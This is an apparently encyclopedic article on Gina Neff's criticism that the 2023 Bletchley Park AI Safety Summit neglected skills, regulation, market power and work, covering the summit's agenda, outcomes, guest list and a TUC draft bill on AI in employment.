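# Gina Neff's criticism of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit agenda

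## The summit, its agenda and where Neff commented on it

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, the first of its kind. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house in Buckinghamshire where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The summit produced a joint declaration and a plan for governments to test new AI models, and hosts were chosen for two further summits. Gina Neff, a sociologist who runs a research centre on technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, commented on it repeatedly in the British media. She mainly criticised the government for leaving skills, work, regulation and the question of who profits from AI off the agenda.

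### What the government planned

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the summit. Two representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, dealt with other governments and the AI companies on his behalf, and they worked fast: Clifford called it remarkable to have achieved so much in ten weeks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a guidance page for the event, lists five objectives, which ministers had first published on 4 September:

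1. a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of why they call for action;
2. a continuing process for countries to work together on frontier AI safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, such as evaluating what models can do and writing new standards;
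5. a demonstration of how safe development would let people everywhere use AI for good.

"Frontier AI" meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The definition changes as the technology advances, so a model can stop qualifying within a year or two. It also excludes most of the software that already ranks job applicants or matches faces on a street, because each such system does one task and counts as "narrow AI". The government kept some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in scope, reasoning that nobody could say how general the riskiest future AI would be.

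The same page defines safety broadly, as the prevention of physical, psychological and economic harms, whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or to the whole world. For the summit, the government chose to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse, where a model helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, for example, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts on human values and intentions. It acknowledged misinformation, bias and discrimination, and "mass automation" (software doing tasks faster and more cheaply than people can) as wider risks, but said publicly that it was leaving them to other forums. Abroad, these were bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. At home, the government pointed to its own white paper on AI regulation.

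The programme followed the same lines. The UK government released it on 16 October, with eight roundtables on the first day in two sets of four. The first set dealt with risks:

- "Risks to Global Safety from Frontier AI Misuse"
- "Risks from Unpredictable Advances in Frontier AI Capability"
- "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI"
- "Risks from the Integration of Frontier AI into Society"

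The last of these covered elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Its published description does not mention jobs. The first question in the second set was "What should Frontier AI developers do to scale responsibly?", and the others were much the same but about national policymakers, the international community and scientists. The day ended with a panel on AI in education. On 2 November Sunak was to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her counterparts from other countries.

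### What came out of it

About 150 people attended, and the guest list also drew complaints. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers the opportunities and risks of AI and commits them to building a shared scientific understanding of those risks. On the second day, some countries and the main developers agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the commitments in qualified terms, with countries committing to develop state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances" and companies agreeing to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. These commitments were voluntary, and several participants said that such commitments would eventually need a legal basis.

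The countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Britain presented its new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models that was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Sunak had announced it a week earlier in a speech at the Royal Society, as Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. The participants postponed some more ambitious ideas to those summits, including a rule that developers must prove certain models safe before deploying them, and the question of how to spread AI's benefits and protect people from its harms.

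The discussion of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, was more restrained than the publicity around the summit might suggest. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record the views that the models available then posed no such risk and that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future systems.

### Neff's work and posts

Neff has spent most of her career studying work. She has a doctorate in sociology from Columbia University, and her book *Venture Labor* (2012) is about the people who staffed New York's first internet companies in the 1990s. She argues that they took on so much of these young firms' risk because of a wider change, in which economic risk moved from institutions and collective arrangements onto individuals. A section of the American Sociological Association gave the book an award in 2013. Her comments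 on AI ten years later show the same interest in who bears the risk of a new industry and who profits when it succeeds.

She then turned to data and AI in the workplace. The Reuters Institute's *Gina Neff* describes a project comparing what happens when organisations adopt AI across several countries and industries. In 2021 she moved from Oxford to Cambridge to lead the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which studies the effects of digital technology on work, the environment and trust, according to the centre's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre for Technology*. Some of the centre's work, such as a 2022 report on how British police use facial recognition, concerns the kind of narrow system that fell outside the summit's focus.

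By the autumn of 2023 Neff also led the strategy group of Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme. She is now deputy chief executive of the programme, which has £33 million in investment according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Gina Neff*. She holds a professorship in Responsible AI at Queen Mary, though some profiles still list only her Cambridge post. She was still executive director of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre in July 2026, when it joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership with a new £3 million gift from the Minderoo Foundation, according to the institute's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026). She also sits on the board of the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation that ran one of the events where she spoke during the summit.

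Neff was also involved in British AI policy. A week before the summit, she sat at a table with the minister for AI at a government workshop held to prepare for it.

### Ten days of comment

Neff described her movements in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), a series of seven entries on the Centre's website. Several of her appearances were part of the AI Fringe, a programme of public events that ran separately from the government's summit, from 30 October to 3 November, to widen the discussion. The advisory firm Milltown Partners organised the programme. Donelan thanked the firm in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe* for events in London, Oxford, Cambridge, Bristol, Edinburgh and beyond.

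- 25 October, Royal Society, London. By day Neff joined the government workshop, which looked for risks that AI might pose across the sciences. In the evening she spoke on a public panel about the short-, medium- and long-term risks of advanced AI, alongside speakers from Human Rights Watch, the AI company Stability AI, the union Unite, the University of Cambridge and the Tech Global Institute. The two events are easy to confuse. The Royal Society's *Science x AI Safety* (2023) advertised the panel as independent of the government and outside the official run-up to the summit.
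- 26 October, Royal Society and BBC studios. Neff heard Sunak's speech, then gave the BBC an interview about the summit's agenda, which it used on the Six O'Clock News, on Radio 4 bulletins and online. She discussed the agenda, aims and attendees with Jane Garvey on Times Radio. That evening she joined the mathematician Hannah Fry on the BBC's Newscast podcast to talk about what AI is and why people worry about its safety.
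- 30 October, British Library. On the first day of the AI Fringe Neff went to sessions on AI hype, on inequality and on the different regions of the UK, mostly, it seems, as a member of the audience.
- 31 October, AI Fringe. Neff gave two television interviews: to Sweden's SVT on the risks and opportunities of AI at present, and to Canada's CBC on whether Bletchley was a good place to start.
- 1 November, London. Neff began the summit's first day on BBC Radio 4's Woman's Hour, where the subject was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. She then chaired a session on automation in the British labour market, part of the day run by the Institute for the Future of Work. Later Andrew Marr interviewed her on LBC, straight after the technology minister Paul Scully, about the effects of AI on jobs and families.
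- 2 November, AI Fringe. Neff sat on a panel about how AI will change the skills people need over the next decade, with speakers from bodies that included the Equality and Human Rights Commission.
- 3 November, Royal Society. Neff attended a meeting on a possible partnership between Britain and India on responsible AI, which the UK government supported.

### How much of it is on record

Neff was not at Bletchley Park on either day. According to her diary, she was in London throughout 1 November. On 2 November she went from the panel to Cambridge, where Magdalene College admitted her as a fellow, and then back to London for a dinner with people who work on AI policy. She does not say whether the government had invited her to the summit. So she was judging it from its published plans, Sunak's speech and conversations with people close to it.

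Neff made her two best-documented statements, at the Royal Society panel and in the BBC interview, about a week before the summit opened. The programme was public by then, but no government had yet agreed the Declaration or the testing plan, so both statements are criticisms of the agenda. She left much less comment on the results, chiefly a remark in the diary that she and her dinner companions all thought the week had shown how much work remained.

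Neff made most of her comments in short broadcast appearances, and little of what she said is in print. Computer Weekly quotes a few sentences from the panel. The BBC's online article quotes two sentences, and the Fijian broadcaster FBC News republished its text on 28 October as *Rishi Sunak says AI has threats and risks* (2023). The diary fills some of the gaps, but it is a friendly, hurried record on her own centre's website, and it has more detail on whom she met than on what she argued.

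In her diary entry, Neff sums up her LBC interview of 1 November in almost exactly the words that the BBC had quoted six days earlier. She may have used the same line twice, or the entry may borrow from the earlier quotation, so it would be unwise to count the two as independent evidence of what she said on air.

Recordings are a better check than press quotations, which tend to leave out the surrounding qualifications. The Centre posted a video of the Royal Society panel on 7 November, under the title Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Safety* (2023), and linked to the Newscast audio from Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *BBC Newscast* (2023). For the BBC bulletins, Times Radio and LBC, the diary gives the minute when Neff comes on.

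## What Neff said the agenda left out

Neff told the BBC on 26 October 2023 that "the concerns that most people care about are not on the table," in the text that FBC News republished. Her examples were digital skills and the way people work with powerful AI tools. In her diary entry for that day, she wrote that the summit would not consider policies to build people's skills and literacy for working with AI, strengthen regulators, or pass legislation that suits the new problems. The entry does not mention market power, which she had raised at the Royal Society the evening before, or AI-generated abuse imagery, which she discussed on Woman's Hour a week later. She made her case across several appearances and may never have presented it as a single programme.

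Most of the detail on what she wanted done comes from a policy brief that her centre had published ten days earlier with two other Cambridge bodies. *Generative AI* (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023) is mainly about productivity, and asks how Britain could benefit from software that produces text, images and video on request. Neff did not write the brief, but she signed its foreword with the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, and she cited it in her diary. Glenster and Gilbert leave existential risk aside, partly because a government taskforce was already working on AI safety, and they want British firms to use much more AI. Neff supported wider use of the technology, on conditions, even as she criticised the summit.

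### Skills, regulators and legislation

Glenster and Gilbert doubted that Britain could compete with American companies in building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other firms base their products, because it lacked the capital and computing capacity. They thought it could lead in applying such models, but fifteen years of digital innovation had had no discernible effect on measured British productivity, and only a minority of firms used existing digital tools well. Generative AI could widen the gap between those firms and the rest. Glenster and Gilbert therefore gave top priority to spreading knowledge of the tools and access to them. They recommended new school and university curriculums that included critical thinking about AI, short vocational courses, and training that employers and workers designed together.

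Neff wrote in her diary that the brief also recommends tax breaks for investment in AI skills. The press release, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *UK needs AI legislation to create trust* (2023), has nearly the same wording. The brief's tax credits are instead for businesses that apply generative AI to their existing operations or develop new products with it. Such a business would presumably train some of its staff, so the two ideas overlap. But a firm could claim the credit for installing software and teach very little to its workers, who were the people Neff was talking about.

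Neff accepted the government's basic design for regulating AI. Britain had no general AI law. Existing regulators were supposed to apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own sectors, and Neff wanted them to have the capacity to do this. Glenster and Gilbert call the approach more concrete and pragmatic than the European Union's single comprehensive law, but they object that the principles are "so vague as to be nearly vacuous" and that no regulator had a legal duty to apply them. More than ten regulators dealt with digital technology, so they might also duplicate or contradict one another. Glenster and Gilbert support a parliamentary group's proposal for a central AI office to coordinate the regulators, look for gaps and make sure somebody enforces the rules.

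They also want an AI Bill. When the University of Cambridge announced the brief on 16 October, Neff called a new Bill on data protection, intellectual property and product safety "vital groundwork" for raising productivity with AI. The brief also proposes a ban on high-risk uses, such as running critical infrastructure where people's safety is at stake, and clearer rules on who must test AI systems that British businesses buy from others.

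Sunak disagreed. Computer Weekly reported that in his Royal Society speech he asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Glenster and Gilbert partly agree. They write that very specific rules date quickly and that an overly restrictive regime could itself hold British AI back, so they suggest relying on technical standards while Parliament takes its time. But Sunak's objection is much stronger against rules for future frontier models than against the Bill that Neff described. Parliament can decide who pays when a product causes damage, or whether a developer may copy a novelist's books, without understanding how a neural network works internally.

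### Market power and changes to work

At the Royal Society on 25 October, Neff warned that companies could use AI to build the infrastructure monopolies of the future. In such a monopoly, one firm controls something other businesses need, as a railway company might control the only line to a port. A few firms with advanced AI could then dictate terms to the rest of the economy. She thought the public was interested in AI because of such questions about how it was remaking economies and societies, and said the governments meeting at Bletchley Park would not discuss them.

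Computer Weekly quotes no remedy from Neff, and Glenster and Gilbert's brief offers little help. They predict that a few dominant providers will emerge and raise their prices, but also suggest that competition may make foundation models cheap. Their main recommendation also fits poorly with Neff's warning, since British firms that built their products on American models would become customers of the companies she was worried about. They point out that a firm can switch between providers and that some models are free to download, but these options would help only as long as the alternatives stay good enough. Neff was still speaking in general terms in June 2024, at an AI Fringe event after the second summit, in Seoul. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* (2024), she called for improvements to UK law, better sociotechnical monitoring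 of AI systems, and new narratives about AI that neither treat it as the answer to every policy problem nor cede too much power to a handful of US companies.

On 1 November Neff chaired a session on how automated systems were already changing people's jobs. She wrote afterwards that the benefits were unevenly spread and could make existing inequalities worse. That evening she told Andrew Marr on LBC that, for most people, the effects that needed examining were those on their information, jobs and communities now. At the next day's panel the speakers discussed large differences between regions, in skills and in how ready organisations were for AI. Wilson Wong of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, described people and companies asking themselves whether all of this was up to them. Neff added that without meaningful regulation, the risks of frontier models become a burden on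 "us". *Venture Labor* makes much the same argument about internet workers in the 1990s.

Neff's centre and the Trades Union Congress had set up a taskforce to draft a law protecting workers where employers use AI, with particular attention to privacy, insecure work and discrimination. In their brief, Glenster and Gilbert expected generative AI to automate few jobs completely, but thought losses likely in customer service, administration and the creative industries.

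### AI-generated abuse imagery

Neff discussed child sexual abuse imagery on Woman's Hour with Emma Hardy of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it taken down. Neff wrote in her diary that AI was already increasing the amount of this imagery because many more people now had access to the tools, which she called the "democratisation of harms online". She asked what AI safety would look like "through a feminist lens", but did not propose a particular law. She drew on workshops run by a research network and her former student Julia Slupska, where participants defined their own cybersecurity threats and changed how they protected themselves. Governments had chosen the risks for Bletchley in advance, but using the same method for AI would let the people most exposed to a harm help decide which risks count.

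The Foundation's figures since then support her on the direction of the trend, although they need careful reading. It began monitoring AI material in early 2023, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos increased far more, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The analysts put 2,230 of the 2025 videos in the most extreme category under UK law. If the totals are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen in 2025.

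It has since risen steeply. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the Foundation identified 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about 2.8 times as high. These figures cover only still images, so they are not comparable with the 8,029. All these totals also depend on how hard the analysts look, so children's own reports, which do not, are a useful check. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) gives 420 reports this year from children about sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked or altered, already more than the 397 in all of 2025. British law now bans adapting AI models to make abuse imagery, as well as the imagery itself.

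### Why she treated these as safety problems

Neff treats job training and monopoly as AI safety issues because, as she writes in her first diary entry, safety is not just a future problem or just a technical one, and employers and workers were already facing it. Engineers can test a model before its release, but the harm it does also depends on who uses it, what they know about it and which rules they have to follow. On this view, training managers and funding regulators are safety measures, because an accurate system for ranking job applicants can still be unfair if the manager never questions it and a rejected applicant has nowhere to complain.

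The following day she added an economic argument. Britain would get the benefits of AI only if people trusted it, and they would trust it only if companies designed and used it responsibly. She thought this required skills, working regulators and meaningful legislation, so a government that put these off would lose some of the growth it wanted. She told the BBC that leaving them out "brings its own risks for people, communities, and the planet".

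The government agreed with Neff about trust. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, describes a loss of trust in the technology as "the overarching risk" because it could permanently deny people the benefits. The paper concludes that the risks need more research, while Neff concluded that Britain needed rules and training for the AI it already had.

The link between trust and use is the weakest part of her argument. Glenster and Gilbert report that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than TikTok, and that some employees used it secretly despite their employers' bans. Evidently, many people use AI without much assurance about it. The argument is stronger for organisations. A hospital or bank that fears leaking its data or breaking an unclear law has good reason to wait, and clearer legislation might well persuade it to adopt AI.

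Despite her criticisms, Neff saw value in the summit's work on AI safety. On 31 October she wrote that it helped to bring research together and to do "important horizon scanning" of safety concerns, meaning a systematic search for future problems. She also agreed with Sunak that Britain could not act alone and had to engage all the leading AI powers. That position was contested that week; Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. Neff did not name China, but she probably meant to include it.

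### How much of her list the summit covered

Neff said "not on the table" before the summit began, and the government's records let us compare the phrase with what followed. These records include the discussion paper of 25 October, the chair's summary of both days, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the eight roundtables, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

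| Neff's concern | Discussion paper | Roundtables and chair's summary | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital skills | Media literacy, in passing | Discussed | Education and the digital divide mentioned; workforce skills absent |
| Regulators' capacity | Little government capacity for outside checks on models | Discussed, mainly as capacity across governments | Public-sector capability, for frontier risks |
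| Legislation | No proposals | Discussed, mainly for frontier developers | Left to each country |
| Market power | A section | Mentioned briefly | Absent |
| Changes to work | A section | New jobs mentioned; job losses absent | Employment mentioned as an area where AI is in use |
| Abuse imagery | No section | Crime and online safety only | Absent |

Neff's criticism is weakest on skills. The roundtable on national policy concluded that governments should narrow the digital divide through education and skills to keep public trust, which is nearly the same as her argument. The chair's summary from the UK government also records a discussion of how people could get the skills to use AI as well as to build it. The roundtable on AI in society asked governments to clarify how existing rules apply to privacy, liability and intellectual property, much as Glenster and Gilbert had. That roundtable's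 summary describes societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

Market power got less time. Participants in the scientists' roundtable warned about the concentration of power seen with the internet, and the chair's summary mentions market concentration and monopolisation in part of one sentence. According to the discussion paper's much fuller account, training a frontier model costs so much that small companies struggle to enter the market, and a company with an early lead can extend it by collecting data from its users. The government published the paper the day Neff raised monopolies at the Royal Society, so she may not have seen it by then.

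Neff's criticism was more accurate about work. One of the two examples she gave the BBC was how people work with AI tools. The discussion paper has a fairly reassuring section on labour markets, according to which new technologies often cause temporary disruption and the effects of AI remain uncertain. In the summit's records, participants talk about helping people benefit from newly created jobs, but they do not mention software that manages workers or people who lose their jobs.

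Sunak named child sexual abuse as an AI risk in his speech, and a separate government report on generative AI listed an increase in child sexual abuse images. Yet the discussion paper leaves out DALL·E 3, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, because it counts as narrow AI. A harm that comes largely from image generators was bound to fit badly into a summit on general-purpose models.

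Officials had heard these concerns. Before the summit, the UK government and its partners held 24 events, where participants raised jobs, online harms, monopoly power and education. The government published a summary of their views on 31 October and repeated that the summit would mainly deal with frontier risks.

Taken literally, Neff's phrase was too strong, since people at Bletchley did talk about several items on her list. It is much more accurate as a description of what governments had come there to decide. The testing plan, the scientific report and the Declaration's agenda for further work all deal with frontier AI, and no government made a commitment on workers' skills, jobs or competition. The closest was an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The roundtable summaries are only a few points each, so they may omit mentions of job losses or abuse imagery. Neff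 also said these are the concerns "most people care about", but neither the BBC's text nor her diary cites a poll.

### The same points after 2023

In January 2025, when Keir Starmer's Labour government announced its AI Opportunities Action Plan, Neff returned to the question of who profits. The plan included offering public data to private companies and possibly speeding up small nuclear plants to supply data centres. Neff was the guest on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast about exaggerated claims for AI. According to the notes to the episode, *The UK's Misplaced Enthusiasm* (2025), she explained why the plan was "mostly a blank check for big tech" with little to offer the economy or working people. Those are the programme's words and may be sharper than hers. The position still differs somewhat in emphasis from the 2023 brief, in which Glenster and Gilbert wanted Britain to lobby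 the big cloud companies to build computing clusters in the country, alongside an AI Bill and stronger regulators.

The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Gina Neff'* lists two reports from later that year that address other parts of her case, though the listing does not mean she wrote either. One, from July 2025, concerns the "planet" in her BBC quotation, a subject the chair's summary of the summit covers with a remark about using AI in an environmentally sustainable way. The report suggests that AI could drive a 25-fold increase in the global technology sector's energy use, putting national climate targets at risk. This projection depends heavily on how fast AI use grows and how efficient the hardware becomes.

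The other report, on work, dates from November 2025 and involved hundreds of people from across British fiction publishing. Half of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Participants also feared copyright violations and lost income as AI-written books flooded the market. The novelists were predicting their own futures, so the result is stronger evidence of how threatened they feel than of how many will stop earning a living from fiction. It is consistent with the prediction in the 2023 brief that generative AI would probably lead to job losses in the creative industries.

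## Who was in the room, and who spoke for workers and communities

Neff said much less about who attended the summit than about what it would discuss. Her remarks on participation are scattered through her diary, and most of them concern AI policy in general. On 30 October, at the British Library, she listened to a panel on how to stop AI from widening the gaps in society. Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, described her own journey to Britain for these discussions and asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. Neff wrote that one of her main lessons from the session was "what is lost when we close access to these conversations". The British Library event was open, whereas an African lawyer attending the summit at Bletchley Park would have needed an invitation as well as a visa.

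In the same entry, Neff warned that discussions of responsible AI can leave out the concerns of regional economies. Responsible AI UK, whose strategy group she led, had just consulted people across the regions, and the panel's host, Martha Lane Fox, described meetings in Doncaster that showed how unevenly prepared the country was. Neff's warning was directed more at her own field than at ministers. Two days later she discussed widening public participation with Reema Patel, a research collaborator, and Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. Neff does not record what they concluded.

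Still, Neff evidently expected the summit to hear her own kind of argument. At a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit, she met Genevieve Bell, whom she called one of Silicon Valley's most influential social scientists, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science and technology office. With both of them at Bletchley, Neff wrote, "sociotechnical approaches to really big problems will be well represented". Such approaches treat a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. Neff herself had good access that week, including to a dinner that the City of London hosted with the technology department. But Bell and Nelson could represent this approach without representing anyone whom AI had harmed, and other critics complained mainly about the absence of people who could speak for those harmed.

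### The open letter and the communique

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group coordinated an open letter to Sunak, released on 30 October. Its more than 100 signatories included the main American and European union confederations, Amnesty International and Liberty, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). In the full text, published by the news site NEN, the signatories wrote that the summit had pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI. They called it a closed-door event, too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples were people sacked by an algorithm, people refused fair treatment on a loan because of their postcode, and small businesses being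 squeezed out by large technology companies. They asked for an equal seat at the table for the people most exposed to such harms.

It is unclear whether Neff signed the letter. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* names two individual signatories: Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, who had signed the foreword to the Cambridge policy brief with Neff two weeks earlier. Neff knew some of the organisers well. The letter and her diary share the phrase "the here and now", but many people seem to have been using it that week, so it is not evidence that she helped write the letter.

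Some of the people who did get into Bletchley Park made a similar complaint. Seven organisations and five individuals signed the *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws against harms with a decade of evidence behind them, and to give regulators new powers, because voluntary measures had not worked. They also wanted any new AI safety institute to be independent of industry and to examine systems in real use as well as in the laboratory. They said it should not treat the need for more research as a reason to delay protections that were already justified.

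Nelson and Responsible AI UK both signed the communique. Responsible AI UK's signature makes it closer to Neff's position than the open letter, although her name is not on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so some supporters of regulating present harms took catastrophic ones seriously too. The signatories admitted that they were "a limited few" and could not speak for the communities affected, particularly those outside richer countries.

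### Counting the guest list

The UK government published a list of the governments and organisations that had confirmed their attendance. It has 120 entries, excluding the United Kingdom.

| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Governments | 27 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 |
| Universities, academies and research institutes | about 26 |
| Civil society groups, think tanks and funders | about 20 |
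| Multilateral organisations | 7 |
| Trade unions | 0 |

The government listed academia and civil society under one heading with 46 entries, so the division between them here is approximate. The 20 counted as civil society include some that few people would describe that way, such as the research arm of the AI company Cohere. About as many groups are known for work on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, as for work on present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

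Companies made up a third of the attendee list, and half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). That is a large share, but the numbers alone don't show the dominance by "Big Tech" that the letter's organisers alleged. The list also included two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, and start-ups such as Conjecture and Imbue, although PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* reported that only top technology firms would attend. But numbers are a crude guide to influence, because the list does not give the size of each delegation, and on the second day Sunak met only a small group.

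The complaint about workers is much better founded. The TUC, whose 48 unions had 5.5 million members, did not have a place, while TechUK, the technology industry's trade association, did. The geography of the list also partly supports Bonyo and Neff. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were on it, but no African university was, and neither was any university from Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Neff's own university, Cambridge, was also missing.

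Who attended probably affected what people discussed. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, one of the communique's signatories, reported back from the roundtable on AI in society, where participants used the summit's strongest language about democracy and civil rights. The summit's records don't mention software that manages workers, the subject on which the unions had the most to say. At another London event the day before the summit, the TUC's Mary Towers described AI systems that recruit, direct and assess staff, and warned that they could intensify work to unsustainable levels. A union official at Bletchley would almost certainly have raised this. The records might still have omitted it, since the communique's signatories attended the summit and their opening paragraph mentioned the same kind of software.

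### The government's reply

The government said it had kept the meeting small on purpose. In early October, Matt Clifford said that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that he wanted a tightly focused summit, far smaller than the UN climate conferences, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported. Participants would be those "who have already done thinking in this area", according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). This is a reasonable test for a technical meeting, but who passes it depends on the subject chosen. A union that had spent years studying hiring software would fail because its expertise was outside the summit's subject.

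Everyone else was supposed to contribute beforehand, through a consultation the UK government ran with six partners: the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. Hundreds of people took part, and ministers attended most of the 24 events. Neff was presumably among those consulted, since she had joined the government workshop at the Royal Society. Some participants argued for a sociotechnical approach and for involving citizens, much as she would have. But none of the six partners was a union or community organisation. Officials cautioned that any view in their summary might have come from a single participant, so the summary doesn't show how many people shared a concern.

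They published the summary the day before the summit, eight weeks after the objectives and two weeks after the programme. By then it could still inform the discussion but could hardly change the agenda. Earlier feedback seems to have had more effect. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told PoliticsHome that the original proposal focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government added other risks, such as misinformation, over the summer.

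### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The AI Fringe's organisers wanted to give a platform to all communities, including those that such debates had historically left out. The event's sessions covered most of the subjects Neff raised, but it had no power to decide anything. Three of the organisations behind it, Responsible AI UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI company Faculty, helped edit its follow-up paper and were also official guests at Bletchley.

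The paper came out in early 2024. It had separate chapters for academia, civil society, industry and the public because the organisers did not expect these groups to agree. Contributors to the civil society chapter wrote that the public and civil society were still absent from decisions on AI policy, and proposed involving them in the work of the new AI Safety Institute. The organisers were encouraged that the government's latest plans for regulation reflected some issues from the Fringe, such as bias, privacy and skills. Ministers had been hearing about all of these since their consultation on the white paper, so it is hard to say what the Fringe added.

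Connected by Data also recruited a People's Panel on AI. According to the group's *Data Policy Digest*, the panel's 11 members of the public attended Fringe events, discussed them and ended the week with seven recommendations. One was for a system of governance that "places citizens at the heart of decision making". A panel like this can show what ordinary people think after they have heard the experts and argued with one another, which an opinion poll does not measure, though 11 people cannot statistically represent a population of 67 million. The panel got its own chapter in the Fringe paper and a session at techUK's ethics conference that December, but ministers had no obligation to respond because a campaign group had convened it.

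### The TUC taskforce and its bill

Neff did more for workers' representation through the taskforce on AI at work, which the TUC launched in September 2023. She and Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, jointly chaired its advisory committee, and her centre provided the secretariat. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy describes her as co-chair of the taskforce, but the TUC led that work. At the launch, the taskforce said it was vital for the government to invite workers' groups and the voluntary sector to the summit. This is the closest Neff came to a public demand about the guest list, though the taskforce made the statement. In her own statement at the launch, she called for laws that are "fit for purpose" and did not mention the summit.

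The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted the bill, which the TUC published on 18 April 2024. The committee behind it included techUK, the human resources body CIPD, several unions and MPs from different parties. The committee met three times, and the TUC said the policy was its own, so Neff and the other members did not necessarily agree with every clause.

Most of the duties in the bill apply when an employer uses AI for "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker. In Allen and Masters, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, the steps for an employer who wants software to score staff for redundancy, for example, would be roughly these:

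1. Assess the system in writing before using it, including its purpose, its logic, the data it processes and its risks to health and safety, equality, privacy and human rights.
2. Consult the workers directly, and begin consulting any recognised union at least a month before the first decision.
3. Enter the system in a register of the AI that the employer uses for such decisions.
4. Give a personal explanation to anyone whom a decision might harm, and have a human reconsider the decision on request.
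5. Repeat the assessment and the union consultation at least every 12 months.

Workers could enforce these rights in an employment tribunal. In a discrimination case, the employer would have to prove either that the system had not discriminated, or that it had neither built nor modified the system and had audited it thoroughly beforehand. The bill would also give workers a right to disconnect from work and includes a ban on emotion recognition, software that infers a person's feelings from their face or voice. Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024) describes the emotion recognition ban as outright, but the TUC's outline limits it to high-risk decisions that may harm the worker.

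The most important words in the bill are probably "taken or supported by". British data protection law has special safeguards for significant decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. Many employers could avoid these safeguards by having a manager genuinely review and approve the computer's score, but the bill's duties would still apply. The drawback is that the duties would also cover a lot of routine software, and small firms would find the paperwork hard, which may be why the drafters included a power to exempt the smallest businesses.

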